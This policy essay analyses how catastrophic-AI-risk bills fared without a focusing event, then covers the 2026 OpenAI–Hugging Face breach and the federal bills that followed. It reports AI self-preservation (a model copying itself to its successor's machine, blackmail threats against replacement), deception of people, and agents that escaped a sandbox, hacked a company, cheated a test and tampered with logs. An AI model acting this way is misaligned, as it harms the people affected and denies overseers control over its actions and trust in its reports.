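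One of the two predictions may also be about what people believe and the other about what governments do. Galanis et al. (2026) separate these effects in an economic model of climate disasters and call the gap between them an "attention–policy translation failure". In their account, a vivid flood or wildfire that matches people's idea of climate change raises their sense of the risk by more than the evidence justifies, but policy does not necessarily follow. If the same is true of AI, a model that breaks out by itself should change more minds than a criminal using AI as a tool, because it is closer to how people already imagine dangerous AI. Repeated incidents could then make the public steadily more worried without producing a law.

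Reports of AI incidents are becoming routine. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six more cases of misbehaviour by its models, none with significant consequences, and promised to report future cases even if they harmed nobody (Khaleej Times, *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehaviour, vows transparency*, 2026). An observatory run by the Centre for Long Term Resilience, a British think tank, has recorded more than 1,600 loss-of-control incidents in 2026 (Eastern Eye, 2026). It relies on posts on X, mostly by software developers describing problems at work. At that rate, a minor incident can hardly surprise anyone. Such reports are more likely to influence legislators as crime or unemployment figures do, by showing a trend that someone has to measure and explain.

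## Why did frontier-risk advocates lack a focusing event before 2026, and did they need one?

Before 2026, frontier-risk advocates were warning of a catastrophe that had not happened, so they had no disaster like an oil spill to cite and no bereaved parents to testify at hearings. California and New York still passed laws on catastrophic AI risk in 2025, but both laws require much less of AI companies than the bills their sponsors first wrote. This could mean that advocates never needed a disaster, or that they could win only weak laws without one.

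### A danger without an event

Birkland's definition of a focusing event allows for a warning of future harm, but for most of this period the closest thing frontier-risk advocates had was a series of laboratory tests. *SB 53* (2025), a bill analysis by staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes several. OpenAI's GPT-4 tried to hire someone to solve a CAPTCHA and claimed to be a person with poor eyesight. Another model, due for replacement, put its own code onto the computer meant for its successor. When researchers told Anthropic's Claude 4 that an engineer who was about to replace it was having an affair, the model indicated that it would blackmail the engineer.

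None of these tests could work as a focusing event. They hurt nobody, researchers had arranged them, and companies published some of the results in long technical documents. The public and officials also never discovered the danger at the same time. Insiders often ran the tests, and specialists had been arguing about loss of control for years before most voters used a chatbot.

The feared harm also wasn't tied to any one place, so no senator had an affected constituent to appear with at a press conference. By contrast, Elliston Berry, the student in the deepfake case, lived in Texas, Ted Cruz's state.

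Rising numbers can sometimes take the place of a sudden event, as counts of people already ill with COVID-19 did. A model's score on a virology test, however, indicates only what the model might help someone do, and experts disagreed about how likely that was.

### Letters and testimony as substitutes

With no accident to point to, advocates tried to get attention by having well-known people warn of the danger. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In May the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Several hundred AI experts signed it, including the heads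 of major AI companies.

Company leaders gave Congress the same warning. Two weeks before the May statement, OpenAI's Sam Altman had told a Senate subcommittee that the government should consider licensing the most powerful models. In July Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told the same subcommittee that within two or three years AI might help many more people carry out biological attacks.

These announcements resemble Kingdon's symbols more than Birkland's disasters, because the people who wrote them chose the date and the wording. The concern they raised did reach governments. *Big bang, low bar*, an article on public debate about extreme risks, describes how the question of whether AI threatens humanity's existence came up in the White House, 10 Downing Street and the European Parliament before the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. It is hard to judge how much of this was due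 to the letters, since OpenAI had released ChatGPT only four months before the first one.

The warnings also gave state legislators something to cite where a committee considering a chatbot bill would have quoted a parent. In June 2024, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection opened *SB 1047* (2024), its analysis of the state's first frontier AI bill, by quoting current and former AI company employees who feared that loss of control could end in human extinction.

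The main requests failed, however. No leading laboratory announced a six-month pause, and Congress did not create a licensing system. The warnings also provoked a backlash. An editorial in *Nature* told people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday while AI was already causing harm, and critics quoted in the *Washington Post* compared the worry to a religion.

The public did not rally behind the cause either. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that messages about extinction have not produced sustained mobilisation. The researchers suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and cannot connect extinction with their own lives. They find that concern rises when messages deal with jobs, relationships or mental health, and they tested such messages on 1,063 people. But a bill can pass both chambers of a legislature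 without a mass movement behind it, as California's first frontier AI bill did.

### Do legislators need a story?

Victims helped to pass the deepfake and chatbot laws, so advocates who have only experts might be at a serious disadvantage. Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff tested a version of this idea in an experiment on legislators, which they ran with an AI think tank (*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, 2023).

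Schiff and Schiff (2024) describe an experiment on state legislators' offices in *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*. In late 2021 they emailed more than 7,300 offices, choosing at random which of six messages each received. Some messages told a story, others offered expert information, and those sent to a control group gave only background on a think tank. Each type came in two versions, one stressing technological competition and the other the ethics of AI. The stories included America's rivalry with China and the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error.

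Engagement meant clicking on a link to further material, or registering for or attending a webinar that December. Compared with the control group, expert information raised engagement by 28 percent and stories by 34 percent. Schiff and Schiff conclude that the two were equally effective. The ethical version also did as well as the economic one among both parties.

This is good news for frontier-risk advocates, whose main asset was expert opinion. Offices in states that had not yet legislated on AI were more likely to engage, which suggests that experts can reach legislators who have not yet made up their minds. Legislatures with more staff and longer sessions also engaged more.

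The experiment measured only the first step, though. Voting for a bill that a state's largest companies oppose can be a big political risk for a legislator, unlike clicking on a link. The emails also went out a year before ChatGPT's release, and Schiff and Schiff's examples concern an actual arrest and an actual rivalry. The results therefore don't show how legislators would respond to a story about a catastrophe that hasn't happened yet.

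### Did talk of extinction distract people from present harms?

Critics of the 2023 letters also said that speculation about extinction drew attention away from people AI was already hurting, and that this suited technology companies. If so, frontier-risk advocates were competing with victims of deepfakes and biased software for the same limited attention.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants. The first surveyed 3,000 Americans in February 2024, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and the third 4,800 Americans in June. One group read five news headlines with short introductions about AI as an existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival or control over its future. Other groups read about immediate harms or about benefits,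 and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the answers.

Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the second and third experiments, they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how much it would matter. The existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. A rise of 0.31 points on a ten-point scale in the third experiment was no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

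If existential headlines distracted people from immediate harms, concern about those harms would fall. In the first experiment, ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harms rose slightly, by 0.18 points. In the second, people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower out of ten, but the difference narrowly missed significance after the correction. The larger third experiment found no such drop. In every group of that experiment, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

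A survey of individuals cannot settle whether attention to extinction risk displaces attention to other AI harms in government. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review article, points out that the findings leave open the effects on institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention. Someone answering a survey can worry about two things at once, but a committee that holds a hearing on extinction has less time for deepfakes.

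California provides a little evidence against distraction at that level too. In the month before he vetoed the state's frontier AI bill, Governor Gavin Newsom signed more than a dozen bills on known AI risks. Legislators evidently found time for both, although they might have passed more bills without the frontier one.

How people ranked the risks may be the more important finding for frontier-risk advocates. A politician who read these surveys would have seen that voters took catastrophe seriously but worried more about bias, misinformation and jobs.

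### California's first attempt

In February 2024 State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047. The final text, *Senate Bill No. 1047* (California Legislature, 2024), covered models that used more than 10²⁶ computing operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to protect it from theft, build in a way to shut it down completely, and write a detailed safety protocol. The bill would also have barred the developer from releasing the model if there was "an unreasonable risk" that it would cause or enable a critical harm.

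Critical harms included mass casualties from a biological weapon and at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. They also included harm on that scale from a model acting with little human oversight, if the same conduct by a person would be a serious crime.

The bill would have required developers to get an independent audit every year from 2026 and to report safety incidents to the state attorney general within 72 hours, including any in which a model acted without a user's request and so increased the risk of a critical harm. Penalties for the most serious violations could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, and 30 percent for a repeat violation. The bill would also have created a Board of Frontier Models and required operators of large computing clusters to check who their customers were.

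Wiener defended SB 1047 as a way to act before a disaster occurred. "Let's not wait for something bad to happen," he told TechCrunch, as quoted in Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. The prominent AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported him. Many in Silicon Valley, including OpenAI, staunchly opposed the bill (Gluck 2024, *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*).

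The legislature passed the bill in late August by 48 votes to 16 in the Assembly and 30 to 9 in the Senate, according to *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. A majority of legislators in the AI industry's home state were therefore ready to regulate catastrophic risk before any catastrophe had happened. But the Assembly vote was six short of the two-thirds majority needed to override a governor's veto.

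Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he objected that the bill judged models by their size and cost instead of by how people used them. He argued that a small, specialised model might be just as dangerous, so the law could give the public false confidence. He also objected that it would apply strict standards to a large model's most basic functions.

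In Kingdon's terms, Newsom accepted the problem but rejected the proposal. He agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur", and he explicitly disagreed with people who thought there was no problem to solve.

Newsom's veto message on SB 1047 suggests how an incident might have helped the bill's supporters. He contrasted the bill with those he had signed on "specific, known risks" and said that any state framework must rest on empirical evidence. An accident involving a large frontier model would have given supporters some of that evidence and made it harder to argue that the bill was aimed at the wrong models. Newsom's stated reasons may not have been his only ones, however, and the message also noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

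### An expert report in place of a disaster

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that he had enlisted leaders in the field to help the state develop safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The group's leaders were the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the state's supreme court. The group published a draft in March 2025 and the final report on June 17.

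Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) addressed the lack of a disaster in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. They argued that evidence for a policy can include simulations, adversarial tests and comparisons with other industries, as well as harm that has already occurred. They wrote that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do enormous damage.

One of their comparisons, the Morris worm of 1988, was a failed focusing event. Robert Tappan Morris, a Cornell graduate student, released a program meant to count the computers on the internet. It copied itself out of control and compromised 5 to 10 percent of them within a day. The event was sudden, rare and harmful, and the press covered it heavily. A court convicted Morris under a computer crime law that Congress had passed two years earlier. But the design of the internet did not change, and the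 weaknesses his program had exposed became much harder to fix as the network grew.

Another comparison is with oil companies, whose own scientists accurately forecast global warming decades ago. ExxonMobil's projections were between 63 and 83 percent accurate. The report uses the case to show that models can be good evidence before harm occurs. The case also shows that good models may achieve little, because the companies kept stressing uncertainty in public and were able to delay action.

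The report warned that "policy windows do not remain open indefinitely". It used the term more loosely than Kingdon, to mean the early period in a technology's development when safety is still easy to build in. Such a window can be open while hardly anyone is paying attention, so it doesn't help a bill win votes.

The working group recommended that companies publish more about their safety practices, that the state protect whistleblowers and collect reports of harm, and that outsiders be able to check companies' claims. It took no position on any bill, but it lent expert authority to a less demanding approach, which gave the governor an option he could sign into law.

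### What SB 53 kept and what it lost

After Newsom vetoed SB 1047, the groups behind it, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, promised to keep working on legislation (*Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates*, 2024). Two of the three sponsored the next bill, SB 53. When Wiener introduced it in February 2025, he said he was closely following the working group, according to Tech Policy Press' *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law*. Wiener and the sponsors were textbook policy entrepreneurs who kept a proposal alive and rewrote it to suit the governor who had vetoed it.

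Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto. Its main duties fall on frontier-model developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, which the law defines as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. They must also publish a report with each new model and summarize for the state the risks from models they use internally. The law protects certain employees who report dangers.

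The Assembly committee's staff called the bill "much narrower than its predecessor" and described its approach as very light-touch. The bill sets no safety standard of its own, so a company can choose a weak framework. But it goes somewhat further than disclosure, because a large developer must follow the framework it has published, and the attorney general can penalise one that does not.

SB 53 had no ban on releasing a dangerous model, no shutdown requirement and no new board. It also became weaker as it moved through the legislature. Legislators removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and took contractors out of the whistleblower protections.

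Legislators also narrowed several categories of reportable incident to those that cause harm, so an escape like Mythos's could go unreported. SB 1047 would have covered at least some such near misses. Frontier-risk advocates thus gave up part of a reporting system that could have revealed potential focusing events.

### What changed between the veto and the signature?

Support in the legislature had hardly changed. The final Senate vote was 29 to 8 for SB 53, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), compared with 30 to 9 for SB 1047. Both bills also had the same author and went to the same governor.

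The problem stream changed gradually. Bommasani and colleagues list evidence that had appeared since the veto. OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists on a test, and Anthropic added stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Researchers also found that models could often detect when they were being tested. This evidence made the danger look closer, but Newsom had already accepted in 2024 that the state should act, so it probably isn't the main reason he signed.

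The politics stream shifted somewhat. Anthropic supported SB 53, which made it harder to present the bill as a threat to the industry. Two business groups opposed it outright, while the state's Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations said they would oppose it unless legislators amended it. Federal policy had also changed. Newsom had pointed in his veto message to safety guidance that a federal institute was preparing, but Newsom (2025), in *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message*, cited the absence of national AI safety standards as a reason for California to lead.

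The policy stream changed most. SB 53 replaced developers' duty to prevent harm with a duty to explain how they try to prevent it, and the working group's report, which Newsom called a "roadmap", gave this approach credible support. The bill's supporters answered his objections by rewriting the proposal, without waiting for a new problem to arise.

### New York followed California's text

The New York legislature passed a frontier AI bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025, before SB 53 became law. Two Democrats, State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores, sponsored it. It originally applied to models that had cost over $100 million and used more than 10²⁶ operations, the same thresholds as SB 1047, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Like SB 1047, the version that passed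 barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025, but only after legislators agreed to change it. She objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She first proposed replacing the whole text. Talks seemed to reach a stalemate, but legislative leaders then won back some of what she wanted to remove, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025).

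The Senate passed the amended version 58 to 1 in January 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026*, and Hochul signed it on March 27. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes it as closely tracking California's law in many respects. Lawmakers adopted California's definition of a covered model and lowered the fines. The final law omits the third-party audits included in earlier drafts.

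New York did keep some stronger provisions. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, while California generally allows 15 days. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write detailed rules, and large developers will pay for the oversight. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) | RAISE Act (as amended 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
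| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Yes | No | No |
| Independent audits | Every year from 2026 | None | None |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Oversight | New state board and attorney general | Existing state agencies | New office in an existing department |

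No AI disaster occurred in New York between June and December 2025 that could explain the outcome. The most important change was that California had enacted a law, which gave Hochul a tested compromise to demand and gave companies a reason to want matching rules. Bolukbasi and Yıldırım describe this kind of spread between states, but here it also weakened New York's stronger bill to the level of California's law.

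The politics stream mattered too, because Hochul signed the Act during a fight over whether federal law should override state AI rules. She presented the Act as a response to Washington, writing on X that the federal government "doesn’t care about protecting you from the harms of AI". Both governors used federal inaction as a reason to act, much as other politicians use a focusing event.

### Did the missing disaster make the laws weaker?

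The history of these bills shows that legislators will sometimes regulate catastrophic AI risk before a catastrophe happens. California's legislature passed a demanding bill in 2024 on the strength of expert warnings and laboratory tests, and by the end of 2025 two large states had frontier AI laws. This fits Kingdon's framework, in which a policy window can open without a focusing event. Economic Security California Action's *Victory! Governor Signs SB 53* (2025) describes the law as the end of a campaign lasting several years. Such a campaign is slower than legislating in response to a disaster, but it can evidently succeed.

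The provisions missing from the laws are the best evidence that a focusing event would still have helped. Those dropped could have stopped a company from doing something it wanted to do or let an outsider check its work. The surviving provisions were closer to existing practice. Bommasani and colleagues noted that many AI companies had already published safety frameworks, so a duty to publish one required relatively little change from those companies. Without a disaster, advocates may therefore be able to make voluntary promises binding but find it much harder to impose new requirements.

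California legislators restored outside audits to the state's chatbot laws in 2026, after more families had gone public. By contrast, frontier AI audits were to start in 2026 under SB 1047 and in 2030 under an early version of SB 53, but the requirement was later dropped. The same governor and largely the same legislature handled both subjects. One obvious difference is that only the chatbot bills' supporters could point to victims. Another is that OpenAI had helped write the ballot measure behind the 2026 chatbot law, so that bill faced less resistance from one of the largest companies it would cover.

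A disaster does not guarantee a strong law. The first chatbot law lost its audit requirement even though a boy's death had helped bring the subject to legislators' attention. Both governors may have weakened the frontier bills mainly to protect an industry that brings their states jobs and tax revenue, and they would still have that motive after an accident. Illinois legislators were already considering annual third-party audits for frontier developers in 2025, and the state enacted an audit requirement in July 2026. If they had settled on it before the Hugging Face breach became public, at least one strong provision did not need a focusing event.

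On balance, advocates did not need a focusing event to get laws passed, but the laws were probably weaker without one. The evidence comes from two governors in unusually favourable states. Democrats controlled both states, and both have well-staffed legislatures, the kind that engaged most with Schiff and Schiff's emails. Congress heard many of the same experts from 2023 onwards and had passed no law on catastrophic AI risk by July 2026. Expert warnings may be enough where one party is in charge and a single governor has to be persuaded, but may fail where a bill has to get past two chambers, several committees and a president who opposes regulation.

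## Did the OpenAI–Hugging Face breach open a window for frontier AI law?

The breach of July 2026 gave frontier-risk advocates the kind of event they had lacked, and members of both parties cited it as a reason for a federal law. A bipartisan Senate bill looked possible in early September, but talks had stalled by the end of the month. As of early December, Congress still had not passed a frontier AI law.

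### How well did the breach fit Birkland's definition?

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. The models worked as agents, able to take long series of actions without waiting for a person. They escaped their test environment, reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face to find the test's answers. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16, before it knew who was responsible, and OpenAI said on July 21 that its own models were, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). The agents had reached some internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face found no evidence that they had altered the models it hosts for the public, according to Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* (2026).

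The breach was sudden and unscheduled, unlike ChatGPT's release and the Mythos announcement, whose dates OpenAI and Anthropic had chosen. OpenAI chose when to admit its role, but Hugging Face had already made the intrusion public. The public and most officials therefore learned of the breach at about the same time.

Such a breach was also still rare in July. Lau, Frame and colleagues' *August 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) describes this one as reportedly the first cyberattack that an AI carried out without human direction. It seemed less novel after July 30, when Anthropic disclosed that its own models had hacked three companies during tests, after a misunderstanding with a testing partner left the test environment connected to the internet.

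The breach did little damage, but Birkland's definition covers events that reveal possible future harm, and many officials saw the breach that way. It fits least well with his condition that the harm be concentrated, because the known victims were technology companies, which are at best a community of interest. None of them could appear with a senator, as Elliston Berry had, or describe a loss that an ordinary voter might fear.

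Hugging Face contained the breach with GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model (one that anybody can download and run). It then joined Nvidia, Microsoft and others in an alliance that cited the breach as evidence that defenders need open tools. Parents who testified about chatbots wanted the rules that sponsors were proposing, but the main victim of this breach used it to argue for something else.

### Was "rogue" the right word?

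Many politicians and journalists described OpenAI's models as having gone "rogue", but dozens of public interest groups and academics argued in a July 31 letter that the incident arose from OpenAI's choices about what the system could do, what goals to give it and how to design the test, according to FedScoop's *Public interest coalition urges Congress to investigate OpenAI, Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI had acknowledged that it "intentionally" left safeguards off during the evaluation. Virtualization & Cloud Review noted that this was an internal test with reduced restrictions and that no public product had acted without human direction.

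Later evidence made the word "rogue" easier to defend. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated the breach with Redwood Research, also a nonprofit. METR's president, Chris Painter, told senators that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents, that roughly 1,200 joined a shared message board, and that about 700 took part in compromising Hugging Face (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. The agents had also found ways to cheat on the test, and they spent days trying to hide it, including by interfering with logs.

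Both accounts fit these facts. Nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and OpenAI had removed safeguards that might have stopped them. "Rogue" describes the agents' behaviour fairly well, but the word is misleading if it suggests that no company was responsible.

As Cairney's work on framing would predict, each description suggested a different remedy: an off switch for a rogue machine, and inspections or lawsuits for a careless company. Advocates could combine the two. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, signed the letter blaming OpenAI and also endorsed the main bill to require a shutdown capability.

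### Three bills in three days

Members of Congress introduced three bills on frontier AI between July 21 and July 23, too soon after OpenAI's disclosure to have written them from scratch. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced the Secure AI Development Act on the day of the disclosure. The bill would create a framework for testing frontier models before release and a voluntary system for reporting incidents.

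On July 23 Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. Developers would also have to report incidents and preserve the evidence. The Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown. The maximum penalty would be $20 million per violation, according to the Washington Examiner's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled after hack by rogue model*.

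The posted draft of the Kill Switch Act is dated July 13, three days before the breach became public. Its sponsors still presented the bill as a response to the breach. Their announcement, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), cited both the attack on Hugging Face and the government's use of export controls against Anthropic's models. So the breach explains how they argued for the bill, and perhaps why they introduced it that week, but not why they wrote it.

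Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the third bill, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23, according to both Obernolte's office and the bill history in LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Some accounts date it to June because it is easy to confuse with a draft of a much broader bill that the two released for public comment on June 4 (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). The FRONTIER Act covers one part of that draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

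The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to publish information about their models, manage catastrophic risks, report incidents and undergo independent audits, with duties that vary by company size. It would also replace state rules on these subjects with a single national standard. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who co-sponsored it, said that an advanced system had broken out of its developer's testing environment "just this week" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Another co-sponsor, the California Democrat Scott Peters, warned that the "window to get AI policy right is closing". He seems to have meant the time left before the technology outruns Congress, a looser sense than Kingdon's.

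Prospects for a federal AI law were poor before the breach. In early June many Democrats preferred to wait until after the midterm elections, when they might have more control over the result, according to Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal*. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, replied "It's June" when a reporter asked whether Congress could pass something in 2026.

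The executive branch was also slow to react. An official said that Michael Kratsios, Trump's technology adviser, had been briefed on OpenAI's disclosure and was monitoring the situation (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *White House monitors OpenAI's rogue AI incident*).

Congress then went home for August. Trahan asked for hearings on the FRONTIER Act "when Congress returns", and twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, urged Speaker Mike Johnson to immediately hold hearings with the heads of AI companies. As of early September, LegiScan listed no action on the bill since its referral to two committees the day it was introduced. Attention to the breach grew over the break because investigators published new details and companies kept disclosing more incidents. Downs's cycle predicts that the public would normally lose interest over a break that long.

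### September: a resignation and a possible deal

In early September Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned and posted his reasons on X, writing that both companies were racing towards superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". His post went viral, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), and the next day Anthropic disclosed a fourth case in which a Claude model had reached outside systems during a test.

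Coxon's resignation was not a focusing event in Birkland's sense, because he chose when to resign and the resignation injured nobody. It resembled the open letters of 2023, except that legislators could now consider the warning alongside recent incidents. Lau and colleagues describe how public concern shifted that month from cybersecurity to the loss of human control over AI.

Within days, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay asking the industry to improve its models more slowly. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed and promised to match Anthropic's commitment. AI-related stocks fell worldwide the following Monday. These events made legislation seem urgent in September, so it is hard to say how much of the pressure came from the breach itself.

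The most promising effort in Congress was a private negotiation among Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, and John Thune, the Republican majority leader. Gold (2026) reported on September 10, in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, that senators from both parties might introduce a bill as early as the following week. A day later, Gold reported in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (2026) that the senators were divided over how far the bill should go, but that it was still the most likely route to a law that year.

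The negotiators discussed terms much stronger than anything in force in California or New York. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), which relied on a Senate aide and a lobbyist, described a "duty of care". The commerce secretary could have demanded proof that a company was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm and sent government auditors to test its products. The negotiators were also considering a role for federal courts when the government wanted to block a model's release. In return, the bill would have stopped states from enforcing their own laws on some of the same risks.

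SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, contained a similar duty of reasonable care, which advocates gave up to get SB 53 passed. The duty's return in talks led by two Republicans is probably the best evidence that the summer's events widened the range of measures Congress was willing to consider. However, this is evidence only about a negotiation, and the negotiators never agreed on a text.

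Other senators tried to bypass the talks by asking for unanimous consent, the procedure the Senate had used for both deepfake bills. On September 16, John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked the Senate to pass his AI Emergency Button Act, which would require advanced models sold in the United States to have a kill switch controlled by the companies. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected that a broad mandate might reach search engines and medical software, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Paul proposed a bipartisan committee to study superintelligence, but Kennedy refused because another study could cause further delay.

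### The last two days of September

*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that on September 29 Cruz and Klobuchar confirmed there would be no committee action before the election. Cruz said that the two sides had not agreed on a bill and that any committee vote would have to wait for the lame-duck session, the weeks between the election and the new Congress. He called this frustrating.

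The same day, Warner asked the Senate to pass a new bill that did not yet have a number. It would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with the power to set enforceable technical standards and security controls. Developers would have to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release. They would have to report incidents within 30 days, or 72 hours if an incident posed an imminent threat to national security.

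Cruz objected that the bill gave too much power to the board and the department, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). He said he preferred a role for "independent judges" and that federal standards must also deal with the "patchwork" of state laws.

| Federal proposal | What it would do | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Secure AI Development Act | Set up testing before release and voluntary incident reports | Introduced July 21 |
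| AI Kill Switch Act | Require a shutdown capability and let the government order its use | Introduced July 23 |
| FRONTIER Act | Require audits and incident reports, and override state rules | Introduced July 23 |
| AI Emergency Button Act | Require a kill switch under the company's control | Paul blocked it on September 16 |
| Cruz–Klobuchar talks | Impose a duty of care and allow government audits | Stalled by September 29 |
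| AI Safety Board bill | Create a board that sets binding standards | Cruz blocked it on September 29 |

While Warner was speaking in the Senate, Trump and Johnson had lunch with technology executives at the White House. Trump and six company leaders, including Amodei, Elon Musk and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed an accord on frontier AI. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) lists the four measures each company accepted: internal controls on its models, an internal team to check those controls, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee to receive the reports.

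The outside auditor is notable because legislators had removed an audit requirement from SB 53 a year earlier. But the accord has no penalties and doesn't specify who will choose the auditors or what standards they will use. Trump called it "morally binding", but the accord also says that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws", according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026).

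Congress held its main hearing on the breach the next day, after the talks had stalled. Josh Hawley, who had opened an investigation into OpenAI earlier that month, chaired the hearing, titled "Rogue AI", in a Homeland Security subcommittee. He said Altman had declined an invitation to testify. The whole hearing was about AI agents, unlike the one after the GTG-1002 attacks, and the breach was its central example.

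Hawley wanted developers to pay for the damage their systems cause. Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor who testified, said that existing negligence and product liability laws might apply. He told Tech Policy Press that a clearer law would still be better, because courts applying the existing ones would issue many confusing decisions. He also noted that criminal laws usually require proof of human intent, which is difficult when an AI agent acts alone.

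Senators disagreed mainly about China. Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, said China would not pause if the United States did, and Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, had a similar worry. Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, doubted that a government that tightly restricts the internet would let rogue agents loose in its economy. Nobody at the hearing disputed that the breach was serious, so the debate had shifted from whether there was a problem to the drawbacks of a remedy.

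### What closed the window?

Politicians gave three main explanations for the failure: the calendar, preemption and the president's opposition.

The calendar was the most visible obstacle. The House planned to leave in mid-September and return in early November, and Johnson refused a request from House Democrats to stay until it had passed AI safeguards. He said that an emergency session would make the United States lose the race with China, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*. By September 16, the window for acting before the midterms was "essentially shut", according to Everett and Gold (2026) in *Congress' AI safety window is closing*. Kennedy told them that a full AI bill would be impossible before the election and probably in the lame-duck session too.

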